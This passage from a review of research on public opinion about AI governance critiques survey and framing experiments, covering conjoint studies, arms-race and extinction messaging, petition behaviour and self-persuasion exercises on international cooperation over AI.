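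Across the seven countries, the marginal mean for safety was 12.5 percentage points higher than for innovation. The gap was 2.9 points both for government authorities over technology firms and for international over national rules. Because respondents chose one proposal from each pair, the two marginal means for a feature average 50%. Safety therefore scored about 56.3% and innovation 43.7%, while international rules scored about 51.5% and national rules 48.5%.

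These gaps look smaller than the corresponding gaps in an ordinary poll would, because of how the researchers formed the pairs. They never showed two identical proposals, but both proposals in a pair had the same level about 43% of the time. In such a pair, one international proposal wins and another loses, or neither proposal is international, so the pair reveals nothing about the level. If *q* is the share who chose the international proposal when the other was national, then

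51.5 = 0.43 × 50 + 0.57 × *q*

which gives a *q* of about 52.6%. When the two levels competed directly, then, international rules won by about 53 to 47. The same calculation for safety against innovation gives about 61 to 39. These are the figures to set beside a poll with two options.

Lundgren and Tallberg also estimated how often people would choose each of the eight proposals. Based on their results, people would choose a safety-oriented proposal with international rules made by governments about 59% of the time, and an innovation-oriented one with national rules made by firms about 41% of the time. They would choose a safety-oriented proposal with national rules made by firms about 53% of the time, compared with 47% for an innovation-oriented one with international rules made by governments. On average, people would rather give up both international rules and public authority than safety.

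Concern for safety does not seem to have hidden a strong overall preference for international rules. Suppose every respondent had chosen by safety first and broken ties in favor of international rules. International proposals would then have won every tie between proposals at different levels and half of their other pairs, and their marginal mean would have been about 64%. It was only 51.5%, so either most people cared little about the level of regulation, or those who favored international rules and those who favored national ones nearly canceled out.

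There is evidence for the second explanation. Before the experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether the respondent's country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces" its national sovereignty. People who agreed clearly preferred international rules, while those who disagreed had essentially no preference. Left-right ideology, which the researchers measured with questions on incomes, public ownership and welfare, made little difference. This is consistent with the split between Democrats and Republicans in the Fox poll, since parties can also differ in their views on other countries.

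### Seven countries and three uses of AI

Some countries show larger differences than the average across countries. The table gives the gap between marginal means in percentage points, with the 95% margin of error in brackets. A minus sign means people preferred national rules.

| Country | Safety over innovation | International over national rules |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 14.2 (±3.4) | 7.0 (±3.1) |
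| India | 3.0 (±3.2) | 5.4 (±2.8) |
| Brazil | 9.3 (±1.8) | 4.6 (±1.6) |
| Germany | 21.0 (±1.4) | 4.2 (±1.3) |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 (±2.4) | 3.4 (±2.9) |
| United States | 16.8 (±1.5) | 0.4 (±1.3) |
| China | 1.3 (±1.4) | −4.0 (±1.3) |

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, were the only countries where respondents did not prefer international rules. Americans were evenly divided, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people's preferences reflect their country's position in the competition, as studies of trade and environmental politics have found. That is plausible, because a leading country has more to lose from common limits. But seven countries are too few to test the idea, and China and the United States differ from the other five in many other ways. Chinese respondents may also have hesitated to express support for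 international rules in a survey run by foreign universities.

In China and India, even the preference for safety was too small to distinguish from chance. The Indian estimates are also less certain than usual for a sample of 2,060 people. Few Indians with little schooling took part, so the researchers gave some of them more weight to match the population, and one person could count up to 17 times as much as the average respondent. Without weighting, the preference for safety became statistically detectable in both countries.

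The formats can also rank countries differently. Germany had the lowest support for a pause in the Politico poll, but the second-strongest preference for safety over innovation in the conjoint experiment, well ahead of the United States. A German who wants strict safety rules may think a pause is the wrong way to get them, especially if choosing the pause option also means agreeing that today's AI is good enough.

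People's preference for international rules also varied with the use of AI, from 1.6 points in policing and 2.2 in the workplace to 5.0 in warfare. Lundgren and Tallberg attribute the larger figure to military AI's effects across borders. However, the introduction to the warfare topic mentioned arms races and "international laws of war", while the introductions to the workplace and policing mentioned nothing international. Each introduction balanced benefits and risks, but a balanced text can still bring other countries to mind. Randomly varying the introduction within the warfare topic would show how much of the difference came from it.

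Earlier tasks also seem to have influenced later ones. The preference for international rules was 2.8 points stronger when a topic came third than when it came first, a difference almost as large as the average preference across the experiment. Perhaps repeated comparisons gave people time to form a view on something they had never considered. They may also have grown tired of weighing three features and started to rely on one. The order of topics was random, so this does not bias the comparison between topics, but an experiment with only one topic might have found a smaller preference for international rules.

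### Approving of both and barely preferring one

The conjoint results are compatible with high approval of international cooperation, because choices show which proposal people prefer, while ratings show how much they support each one. In Lundgren and Tallberg's study, the same people chose among and rated the same proposals. International proposals averaged about 4.7 on the seven-point scale and national ones about 4.6, both on the supportive side of the midpoint, 4. Even the least popular combination, innovation-oriented national rules made by technology firms, averaged about 4.5.

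A pollster could have correctly reported public support for international rules by asking only about those, or for national rules by asking only about those. Respondents already wanted regulation before seeing any proposals, giving an average of 5.3 out of 7 when asked whether AI requires it. Approval of a particular kind of regulation partly reflects that general wish, whereas a choice between two kinds shows only which one people prefer.

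In both the conjoint experiment and the Fox News poll, Americans split evenly when they had to choose between internationally coordinated and national regulation. In the experiment, they chose the international proposal over the national one about 50.3% of the time. In the poll, conducted five months later, 51% chose coordination. The results are this close partly by luck, because the surveys used different wording and Fox interviewed registered voters rather than all adults.

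In the Fox poll, Democrats and Republicans leaned six to four in opposite directions. Each party would have split evenly if respondents had answered at random, so the overall split does not mean that Americans are indifferent. An international agreement could therefore face committed opponents as well as committed supporters, even though approval polls might show large majorities for it.

The most useful format depends on the decision. A question about approval is relevant when a government must either sign a finished treaty or do nothing. A question that asks people to choose between proposals is more relevant while politicians can still decide between a treaty and a national law, since voters who approve of both may not mind which one they get. A trade-off question helps if people would actually face the downside it describes.

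None of these surveys fully describes an agreement on superintelligence. Lundgren and Tallberg introduced AI with examples such as self-driving cars and medical analysis, and asked about its use in workplaces, policing and weapons. Their international proposals involved rules agreed by "many countries", without saying whether China or the United States was among them, who would check compliance, or what the rules would cost. An American might reject an agreement that left China free to continue, but accept it if China joined and both countries were inspected. That person had to guess which agreement "international level" meant. A conjoint experiment could randomly vary the membership, inspections and cost to measure how much each affects support, including whether any of them moves Americans away from an even split.

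## Messages about an arms race, shared humanity and catastrophe

Much of what people hear about AI policy comes from people trying to persuade them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American politicians cite a race with China as a reason to regulate AI lightly. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a Senate hearing in 2025, said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules. People who want stricter rules argue, for example, that an AI disaster would threaten every country or that AI could end human life. All of these messages are emphasis frames, which researchers can test in survey experiments.

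### An experiment with four news articles

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested three such messages on 2,000 American adults in June 2018, in the same survey that asked people which products use AI. Every respondent read that an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. For the control group, the article ended there. Each of the other respondents read one of three longer versions:

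- **Nationalist.** Some military and industry leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China, and to develop military systems with American companies. A leaked memo by a senior National Security Council official compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project, the program that built the first atomic bombs, and said that China was on a path to "getting there first".
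- **Arms-race risks.** Some prominent thinkers feared that both countries would rush to deploy military AI that they could not fully understand or control, with possible accidents involving nuclear weapons. Elon Musk said that national competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.
- **Common humanity.** The paragraph about the thinkers' fears was the same, word for word, but a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking replaced Musk's. Hawking said that AI could be "the worst event in the history of our civilization", but that with proper management it could also do the world good.

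Respondents then rated their agreement with two statements, shown in random order, from −2 (strongly disagree) through 0 (neither) to +2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The other was that the United States should make a serious effort to cooperate with China against the dangers of such a race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The examples of cooperation were joint work between research labs and common safety standards.

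About one in eight respondents answered "I don't know" to each statement, and Zhang and Dafoe gave them the average score of the whole sample. The averages below apply the same rule to the published answers, with the change from the control group in brackets. Because of rounding, some changes differ by 0.01 from the differences between the averages shown.

| Article | People | Invest more in military AI | Cooperate with China |
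|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 510 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Nationalist | 505 | 0.54 (−0.08) | 0.46 (−0.09) |
| Arms-race risks | 493 | 0.45 (−0.17) | 0.61 (+0.05) |
| Common humanity | 492 | 0.60 (−0.01) | 0.60 (+0.04) |

With about 500 people in each group, the margin of error for each change is roughly 0.14 points. Only one of the six changes is larger, a drop in support for military investment among people who read about the risks of an arms race. None of the articles had a clear effect on support for cooperation. The nationalist article argued for more military investment but did not increase support for it.

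*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the chapter on this experiment in the Center for the Governance of AI's survey report, describes the one clear effect as a 27% decrease in agreement. But the share who agreed with more military investment was 49% in the control group and 46% among those who read about the risks. The 27% is the fall in the average score, 0.17 points, divided by the control group's average of 0.61, so it depends on where the researchers put zero. If they had numbered the same answers from 1 to 5, the average would have fallen from 3.61 to 3.45, or about 5%.

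The change in points is therefore the better description. It equals about 4% of the scale's full range, or a *d* of about 0.15. Strong agreement was 5 percentage points lower than in the control group (18% against 23%), and disagreement was 6 points higher (20% against 14%).

Even this effect may partly be luck. If none of the articles had any influence, the chance of at least one of six comparisons reaching the usual threshold for statistical significance could still be as high as about one in four. The effect's direction makes sense and the researchers registered their analysis in advance, which are reasons for some confidence, but a larger study would need to confirm the result.

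The experiment was also a weak test of race messages in general, because the control group had read much of the message too. The control article reported an arms race, and the statement about cooperation, which all respondents saw, mentioned "the dangers of an AI arms race". Earlier in the published questionnaire, respondents rated five policy problems drawn at random from a list of thirteen. One of the thirteen was a US-China arms race, whose description matched the arms-race-risks article almost word for word, apart from Musk's quotation. If the survey followed the order of the questionnaire, 766 of the 2,000 respondents, including some in the control group, had read the message before the experiment began. The experiment can therefore show what the longer articles added, but not how people respond to hearing about a race for the first time.

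### Supporting both military investment and cooperation

Although the two statements look like opposites, respondents' support for investment was almost unrelated to their support for cooperation, with a correlation of −0.05 across the sample. A correlation of −1 would mean that support for cooperation fell in perfect proportion as support for investment rose, while 0 would mean that the two had no straight-line relationship. Squaring the correlation shows that a straight-line prediction from one answer would explain only 0.25 percent of the variation in the other.

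A person can consistently support both policies. They may want strong military AI in case talks with China fail, or believe that China will only negotiate with an equal. But the question format may have hidden some real opposition between the policies. Respondents were asked whether they agreed with each statement, so acquiescence would have pushed the correlation upwards.

The Center for the Governance of AI also writes that 29% of those who supported cooperation supported military investment. That is hard to reconcile with a correlation near zero, which implies that supporters of cooperation were about as likely to support investment as the whole sample, 48% of whom did. Perhaps the 29% covers only one of the two "agree" answers.

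*Appendix C* gives the correlation for each group: −0.06 in the control group, −0.03 for the nationalist article, −0.12 for arms-race risks and −0.01 for common humanity. The researchers conclude that people who read about the risks were more likely to see the two policies as mutually exclusive, but the figures are too uncertain to support that. With about 500 people in each group, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.09, so −0.12 and −0.06 could easily come from groups with the same underlying opinions.

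Zhang and Dafoe advised that future messages explain the trade-off, for example in an opinion article or video on how American investment in military AI makes cooperation with China less likely. This would address people who want both policies because they have not noticed a conflict. It would have less effect on those who want both as insurance, since they already have a reason to support both.

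Doubts about whether cooperation would work may also have mattered. Later in the questionnaire, respondents estimated, on average, a 48% chance that the United States and China could cooperate to make AI systems safe and aligned with human values, and a 40% chance that they could cooperate to prevent AI surveillance from violating privacy and civil liberties. The articles about risk gave readers a reason to want cooperation, but no reason to expect that China would keep its side of an agreement. A reader could accept what the articles said about accidents and nuclear escalation and still think it unwise to give up American advantages.

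### The argument and the person quoted

The articles differed in both their arguments and the people they quoted in support. The nationalist article quoted an unnamed official with access to secret information, while the other two quoted famous men who did not work for the government. If one article had proved much more persuasive than another, readers might have been responding to the argument, the speaker, or both.

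The arms-race-risks and common-humanity articles show the problem most clearly, because they were identical except for the quotation. One reduced support for military investment by 0.17 points and the other by 0.01. The 0.16-point gap is barely larger than its margin of error. If the gap is real, the quotations must have caused it, but they differed in several ways. Musk spoke about competition between nations and a world war, which bears directly on whether to build more weapons. Hawking spoke about AI in general and ended hopefully, which may have calmed some readers. People may also have trusted the two men to different degrees.

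The Hawking article was a weak test of the "common humanity" message because most of it was about the arms race. Only the references to "our civilization" and "the good of the world" suggested that Americans and Chinese people share an interest. Its small effect of +0.04 on support for cooperation therefore does not show that appeals to shared humanity fail. A better test would use an article stating outright that an accident in either country could harm both, and perhaps quoting an American and a Chinese scientist who agree on this.

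To separate argument from speaker, researchers can vary them independently. They might write one argument about war and one about shared interests, and present each either without a source or as the view of the same named scientist. With four groups, the design would look like this:

| | No source | Named scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of war | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Shared interests | Group 3 | Group 4 |

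Comparing the rows would show the effect of changing the argument, and comparing the columns would show the effect of adding the name. If the name helped one argument more than the other, the difference between groups 1 and 2 would not match the difference between groups 3 and 4. The scientist would have to hold both views, since otherwise the researchers would be falsely attributing a view to a real person.

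People's associations with a speaker also change over time. In 2018 the article introduced Musk as the head of Tesla and SpaceX. He has since campaigned for Donald Trump, so a new survey with the same quotation would also give respondents a hint about which political side the warning comes from.

### Hopeful and frightening messages about AI

Other message experiments have looked at general attitudes towards AI, so they bear on international cooperation only indirectly. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,936 American adults from a nationally representative panel in March 2020. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One read a "social progress" sentence, according to which AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. Another read a "Pandora's box" sentence, which mentioned many dangers and ended with the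 possibility that AI "could spell the end of humanity". A third read both sentences, and the control group read neither.

The researchers measured support for AI itself by combining three questions, on developing AI, funding research on it and banning it, into a score from 0 to 4. The social-progress group averaged 2.59 and the Pandora's-box group 2.41 (*d* = 0.17). The control group averaged 2.50, and neither group differed significantly from it. People who read both sentences averaged 2.55. Mentioning the end of humanity in a single sentence evidently did little to turn people against AI.

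Bingaman and colleagues also varied the pictures that came with the text. Respondents saw Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, friendly-looking robots, the killer machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films, or no pictures. The pictures made no clear difference on their own, but they did in combination with the sentences. Support was highest, at 2.70, when people read about social progress and saw the voice assistants, and lowest, at 2.22, when they read about Pandora's box and saw the film villains.

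That gap of 0.48 points is more than twice the effect of the sentences alone, but it probably exaggerates the effect of matching words and pictures. There were sixteen combinations, with about 120 people in each. Even if neither text nor pictures had any effect, the highest and lowest groups would typically differ by about 0.3 points. The statistical test for the combination as a whole still detected a small effect.

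Longer texts can move opinion further. An online experiment in May 2024 used mock news articles of just over 400 words, one on the benefits of AI and one on its risks. Both covered jobs, health care, public safety and education. The analysis included 829 Americans who read about benefits, 877 who read about risks and 1,330 who read only a definition of AI. The benefits article raised support for developing AI by 0.24 points on a scale from 1 to 7, and the risks article lowered it by 0.67.

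The two articles therefore left their readers 0.91 points apart, or 15% of the length of the scale, compared with less than 5% for the two sentences in Bingaman and colleagues' experiment. A page of concrete examples, such as students who never learn to write, gives people more to think about than one sentence about dangers in general.

Part of the larger effect may come from how the 2024 researchers selected respondents. They removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to skip. They were thus comparing patient readers with a mixture of patient and impatient people, and the two groups may have had different views on AI from the start. The comparison between the two articles is more reliable, because the researchers applied the same rule to readers of both.

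The experiment also measured how important people thought federal regulation was. The risks article raised this rating by 0.21 points, while the benefits article did not detectably lower it. The risks article therefore had a smaller effect on support for regulation than on enthusiasm for the technology. Because the question was about the federal government, even that effect could reflect a wish for purely American rules.

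Some critics fear that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. People read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its possible benefits. Respondents worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones, and they still worried about immediate harms after reading apocalyptic headlines. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate therefore need not treat the two kinds of risk as "either-or".

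The result suggests that advocates who argue for a treaty by warning of catastrophe are unlikely to lose the support of people who care mainly about present harms. But such warnings might not win support for the treaty, since people can become more worried without favoring any particular remedy.

### From opinion to action

Campaigners want people to sign petitions and contact their representatives as well as agree with them. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) measured both opinion and action in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. In late 2024 they gave 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy one of three political statements about the effect of AI and automation on the economy, or no statement. The optimistic statement included promises of growth, new jobs and policies to promote the technology. The pessimistic one included predictions of fewer and worse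 jobs and a promise to protect workers. The balanced one combined elements of both.

Among people given no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. These changes are modest, but the sample of more than 11,000 respondents was large enough to distinguish all three from chance.

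In the control group, 45% said they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The share was about 3 percentage points lower among people who read the optimistic or balanced statement, even though the balanced statement increased demand for government action. Perhaps readers who had just learned that experts expect both gains and losses felt less sure which petition to support.

Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they intended to sign a petition, but only about 3% did so when they could follow a link at the end of the survey. A message that raises stated support for an AI treaty by a few percentage points might therefore increase signing by much less. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

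The researchers wrote the fictitious statements in this experiment so that respondents would not mistake them for a real leader's speech. This kept the effect of the arguments separate from feelings about any politician. The experiment therefore did not test party cues, which are signals about where a party or its leader stands on an issue. Voters who know little about AI treaties may pay more attention to what politicians they trust think of such treaties than to a paragraph of argument.

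Party cues could strongly affect support for cooperation on AI, because Democrats and Republicans already lean in opposite directions on international coordination. Trump's endorsement of joint safety standards might raise support among Republicans and lower it among Democrats. The average effect could then be close to zero even though many people had changed their answers. To detect this, a researcher would have to compare the endorsed proposal with an identical one that mentions no politician, and report the effect for each party separately. The message experiments described here did not do this, so they don't show how far a leader's endorsement would outweigh the arguments.

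In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages about the risks of AI would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. They wrote eighteen short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Respondents answered fifteen questions, each showing four of the messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling each time.

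Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy and campaign organizations, conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to dangers nobody has experienced.

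The ranking cannot support such a strong conclusion. When people choose between messages, some theme has to come last, even if all six would persuade them. The survey had no control group that saw no message and did not measure opinions before and after, so it shows that Americans found existential risk less compelling than jobs, but not whether a warning about extinction would make them more likely to act than no message at all. It also relies on people's ability to predict what would move them, and the petition results from Battiston and colleagues suggest that people greatly overestimate how much messages would do so.

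With only three messages per theme, one badly worded message can also distort the ranking. This happened with mental health, where a line about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt "what's even real" pulled the average down. Without that line, people would have chosen the theme's messages as best and worst about equally often. Existential risk did not come last in every group; among people aged 18 to 24, it ranked fourth of six.

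The theory that people cannot engage with the end of the world does not fit nuclear weapons well. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as a success in changing public opinion. They explain that viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If they are right, warnings of catastrophe persuade when people can picture it. In their own test, messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk, and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. A warning about AI and nuclear weapons might therefore be more useful than one about extinction for a campaign that needs support from both parties, although the survey included no question about cooperating with another country.

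### Fear of AI and support for cooperation

Of these experiments, only Zhang and Dafoe's measured support for cooperation between countries. The others measured support for the technology, demand for government action at home, concern, or willingness to act. The evidence suggests that a message that raises concern about AI will not necessarily raise support for an international agreement.

In the seven-country survey by Lundgren and Tallberg, people had a stronger preference for rules that put safety before innovation if they saw AI as riskier, found its consequences harder to predict, or expected it to affect them personally. The preference for international rules was instead linked to people's views on national sovereignty. These are correlations, so they do not show what would happen if a message made people more worried. But they suggest that fear of AI has more effect on what people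 want the rules to achieve than on which level of government they want to make them.

The 2018 experiment fits this pattern. Americans who read about the dangers of an arms race became a little less willing to join it, but hardly more willing to give up an advantage to cooperate with China. A frightening message can make people want their own country to be more careful. To want an agreement, they must also believe that the other side would be careful, and a message about catastrophe gives them no evidence of that.

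## Guided questioning and imagined crises

The messages in those experiments gave readers an argument. Researchers can also try to get respondents to do the reasoning themselves. In guided questioning, they ask a series of questions that leads people towards a conclusion without stating it. In an imagined crisis, they put people in the position of a leader who has to act. Both methods are meant to produce self-persuasion, in which people change their minds through their own reasoning.

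A post on LessWrong, an online forum with many discussions of AI risk, describes a small randomized test of each method in the United States. The post was online by May 2026 and was not peer reviewed. The first experiment, with 39 people, used questions about whom participants would trust with sole control over superintelligent AI, which led most of them to conclude that nobody qualified. The second, with 40 people, used a vivid scenario in which the participant was the US president and had to decide whether to strike China first after an AI breakthrough there. Neither exercise significantly changed attitudes towards cooperation.

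Those attitudes were already favorable. Across the two experiments, people gave these average answers on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Statement or rating | Average |
|---|---|
| "No single country should have sole control over superintelligent AI" | above 6 |
| Almost no one can be trusted with sole, permanent control | about 6 |
| A joint international project would be preferable to a competitive race | 5.6 to 6.1 |
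| Trust in any single entity to control superintelligent AI | about 2 |

The pattern held for both liberals and conservatives. They differed sharply only on the strike, which 90% of conservatives and 20% of liberals authorized. Even then, the two groups' attitudes towards cooperation were statistically indistinguishable.

With so few participants, only a very large effect would have stood out from chance, so the experiments do not show that the exercises had no effect. The author's summary omits the full wording of the exercises, the recruitment method, the size of each group, and the difference between the groups' averages and its margin of error. It also omits the number of liberals and conservatives who made the strike decision. If there were ten of each, the percentages represent nine conservatives and two liberals. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than once in a hundred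 such experiments, so the political split is probably real. Its size is much less certain, because nine out of ten is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

### Would people accept sole control of anything?

One interpretation of the experiments is that public opinion is probably not the main obstacle to international cooperation on AI. On this view, people already support cooperation, distrust control by one party and would accept slower progress in their own country, so campaigners should look for the obstacle elsewhere.

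A commenter objected that people would give the statement about sole control a 6 or 7 no matter what was being controlled. Few people want one country to have sole control of anything, so their agreement may be weak evidence of their views on AI. The commenter found the support for a joint project slightly more surprising, but thought it would depend heavily on the phrasing and the rest of the survey.

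Acquiescence probably does not explain all of these answers, because people who simply favored high numbers would also have given high trust ratings. This does not answer the commenter, however, because people might distrust any single holder of a powerful technology.

The missing test would change the technology and keep the rest of the statement the same. A researcher could randomly assign each respondent to read that no single country should have sole control over superintelligent AI, technology for cooling the planet, or weather satellites, with each respondent seeing only one of the three. Cooling the planet would affect every country and could go badly wrong, while weather satellites are useful and fairly harmless. The table shows three invented sets of averages and what each would suggest.

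| Superintelligent AI | Cooling the planet | Weather satellites | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | 6.1 | 6.1 | People reject sole control of almost anything |
| 6.2 | 6.1 | 4.5 | People reject sole control of powerful, risky technology |
| 6.2 | 5.0 | 4.5 | People have a particular objection in the case of AI |

The same design could test the guided questions if half of each group answered them first, with the technology's name changed to match. If agreement rose equally for all three technologies, the questions would have reminded people of a general dislike of concentrated power. If it rose only for AI, they would have reminded people of something they consider special about AI.

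Even the first result in the table would not make people's opinion about AI insincere, since a person who opposes every monopoly also opposes one country's monopoly on superintelligence. But in that case, high agreement would not show that people have thought about superintelligence, or that they would give anything up to prevent that monopoly.

The inference about public opinion has another weakness, because people can agree with a goal and still put other things first. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that 62.7% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society". When another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.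 Public opinion could likewise hold back a treaty on AI cooperation that the public does not oppose, if voters care more about other issues or, like Americans overall in the seven-country conjoint experiment, do not prefer international rules to national ones.

### Giving reasons and explaining a policy

Self-persuasion can work in more than one direction, depending on what people are asked to think about. *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) compared asking people to list reasons for their view of a policy with asking them to explain, step by step, how the policy would work. People can give a reason by naming a value or a feeling, but explaining a policy requires knowledge that most people lack. The researchers expected people who tried to explain a policy to notice that they lacked this knowledge and become less sure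 of their opinion.

Their first experiment involved 198 Americans and six policies, including sanctions on Iran and a flat tax. Participants rated their support from 1 to 7 and explained two of the policies. The researchers measured how extreme an opinion was by its distance from the midpoint:

extremity = | rating − 4 |

Ratings of 6 and 2 therefore both have an extremity of 2. Among the 87 people who rated their support both before and after explaining a policy, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. The researchers asked the other 111 people for their opinion only afterwards, to check that the change was not just an attempt to look consistent with a poor explanation. This group's average extremity was 1.19. In a second experiment, with 112 people, explaining a policy again moderated opinions, while listing reasons left their extremity unchanged. In a third, people with strong views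 were less likely to donate a 20-cent bonus to a campaign group after explaining a policy than after listing reasons.

The result did not hold up in larger studies. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second and third experiments with samples of 306, 405 and 343. People again felt that they understood less after explaining a policy, but their opinions stayed as extreme as before. Justifying an existing opinion made it stronger. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, studied 5,139 people in Hong Kong and found that opinions were more extreme when people had set out their understanding of a policy, the opposite of the original effect. Some of the difference may be because the Hong Kong study dealt with more controversial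 issues, in a city that had recently been through a political conflict. Some evidence also suggests that explaining a policy moderates opinions only on issues that people judge by consequences, not on matters of principle.

The guided questions about superintelligence were closer to the task of listing reasons. Participants considered why they would or would not trust a particular holder of power, but did not have to explain how an international project would work. The replications suggest that such questions would strengthen existing distrust. Explaining the project might instead expose doubts about who would pay for it, who would inspect the laboratories, and what would happen if a member left. If the original finding were right, an exercise meant to encourage careful thought would reduce support, moving someone who rated the project at 6 towards 4.

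Measuring extremity can also reveal changes that don't show up in an average. If half of a group rates a policy at 2 and half at 6, and everyone moves one point towards the middle, extremity falls from 2 to 1 while the average stays at 4. The reported results of the LessWrong experiments concern average attitudes, so they would not show such a change.

The conclusion people reach through the guided questions may also have too little bearing on the attitude the questions were meant to change. Someone who decides that nobody deserves sole control could still favor a joint project, a ban on building superintelligence, or several competing systems that keep each other in check. They might also distrust the officials who would run a joint project. To move people towards cooperation in particular, the questions would have to compare these alternatives, including the weaknesses of a joint project.

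### Reflecting on human extinction

A short prompt to reflect can have a large effect when it bears directly on the question that follows. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. It compares three outcomes:

- no catastrophe
- a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity
- a catastrophe that kills everyone

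In the British and American samples, a large majority ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people as the second best, and one that kills everyone as the worst. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two. The first difference is greater in number of deaths, at 80% of the population compared with 20%. But humanity could recover after the second outcome and not after the third, so someone who cares most about the long-term future will find the second difference greater. The researchers described this as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

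In the British sample, 23% of people who ranked the outcomes in the expected order found extinction uniquely bad. Another group was asked, in a few added sentences, to consider the long-term consequences and was told that humanity could still have a long future if some people survived. This raised the share to 50%. In an American sample, the same sentences raised it from 19% to 39%.

These percentages exclude people who ranked the outcomes differently, and more people did so after reading the added sentences. That could have distorted the comparison, but the share still rises from 19% (50 of 257) to 39% (97 of 248) when everyone in the British groups is counted, so the exclusions cannot explain the effect.

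The prompt encouraged people to think, but it also told them which consideration to think about and why it mattered, which makes it partly an emphasis frame. It was closely tied to the question, so someone who had not thought about recovery now had a reason to change their answer without further argument.

Schubert and colleagues also offer a way to test the commenter's objection. They asked another group of British respondents to compare the same outcomes for zebras instead of humans, and 44% found extinction uniquely bad. Changing only the species showed that people don't judge every extinction by the same rule. The researchers think people feel more strongly for human victims and therefore focus on the immediate deaths.

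Changing one judgment may not change people's wider priorities. Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction this century would have to be for its prevention to become society's highest priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a risk to a city of one million people, so that they might notice how much larger the risk to all humanity was. This lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% in the control group to 9.5%. Participants then weighed preventing extinction against five other issues, such as education and homelessness, on a scale from −3 to +3. The average was 0.64 for those who had considered the city and 0.54 for the others, a difference that chance could easily explain (*d* = 0.07).

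That null result is more informative than those from the LessWrong experiments. With about 500 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference was roughly 0.18 points, so an increase of more than about 0.3 points is unlikely. People lowered the threshold at which extinction should come first but hardly changed how they ranked it against other problems.

Teaching people to reason about expected value did not change their priorities either. In another experiment, with 568 Americans, Coleman and colleagues gave some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in the method, which multiplies the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it would be. By this rule, an unlikely disaster can deserve more attention than a likely inconvenience. Most trainees passed the practice problems, and the researchers told them to apply the method to the questions that followed. They still gave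 extinction about the same priority as the control group did (−0.69 against −0.68). The training also lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century from 12% to 5%, which weakened the case for prioritizing it.

### Decisions inside a war scenario

An earlier pilot study, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, gives the full text of a scenario much like the one in the second LessWrong experiment. In it, advisers tell the president that China has an AI system that is rapidly improving itself and plans to give that system control of the military within days or weeks. China is concealing its position, and more reliable intelligence will not arrive in time. The national security team unanimously recommends an immediate strike with every available means, and the only remaining decision is whether to authorize it.

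The 42 participants all came from a LessWrong channel on the messaging service Telegram. About half read the scenario, and 38% of those readers authorized the strike. All participants then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China over the next hundred years. Those who had read the scenario gave higher estimates for all four. For example, they put the chance of mutual inspections of AI laboratories at 28%, compared with 23% in the control group, and the chance of moving most AI research into a jointly monitored project at 20%, compared with 13%.

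A combined test of the four estimates gave a *p*-value of 0.040, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. If the test treated the four answers as independent, it overstated the evidence, since people who are optimistic about inspections will probably be optimistic about a joint project too. The pilot also measured what people expected, which can differ from what they want. Someone might expect a frightening crisis to force governments into an agreement without changing their own view of such agreements. The pilot and the later experiment are therefore compatible, even though only the pilot found an effect.

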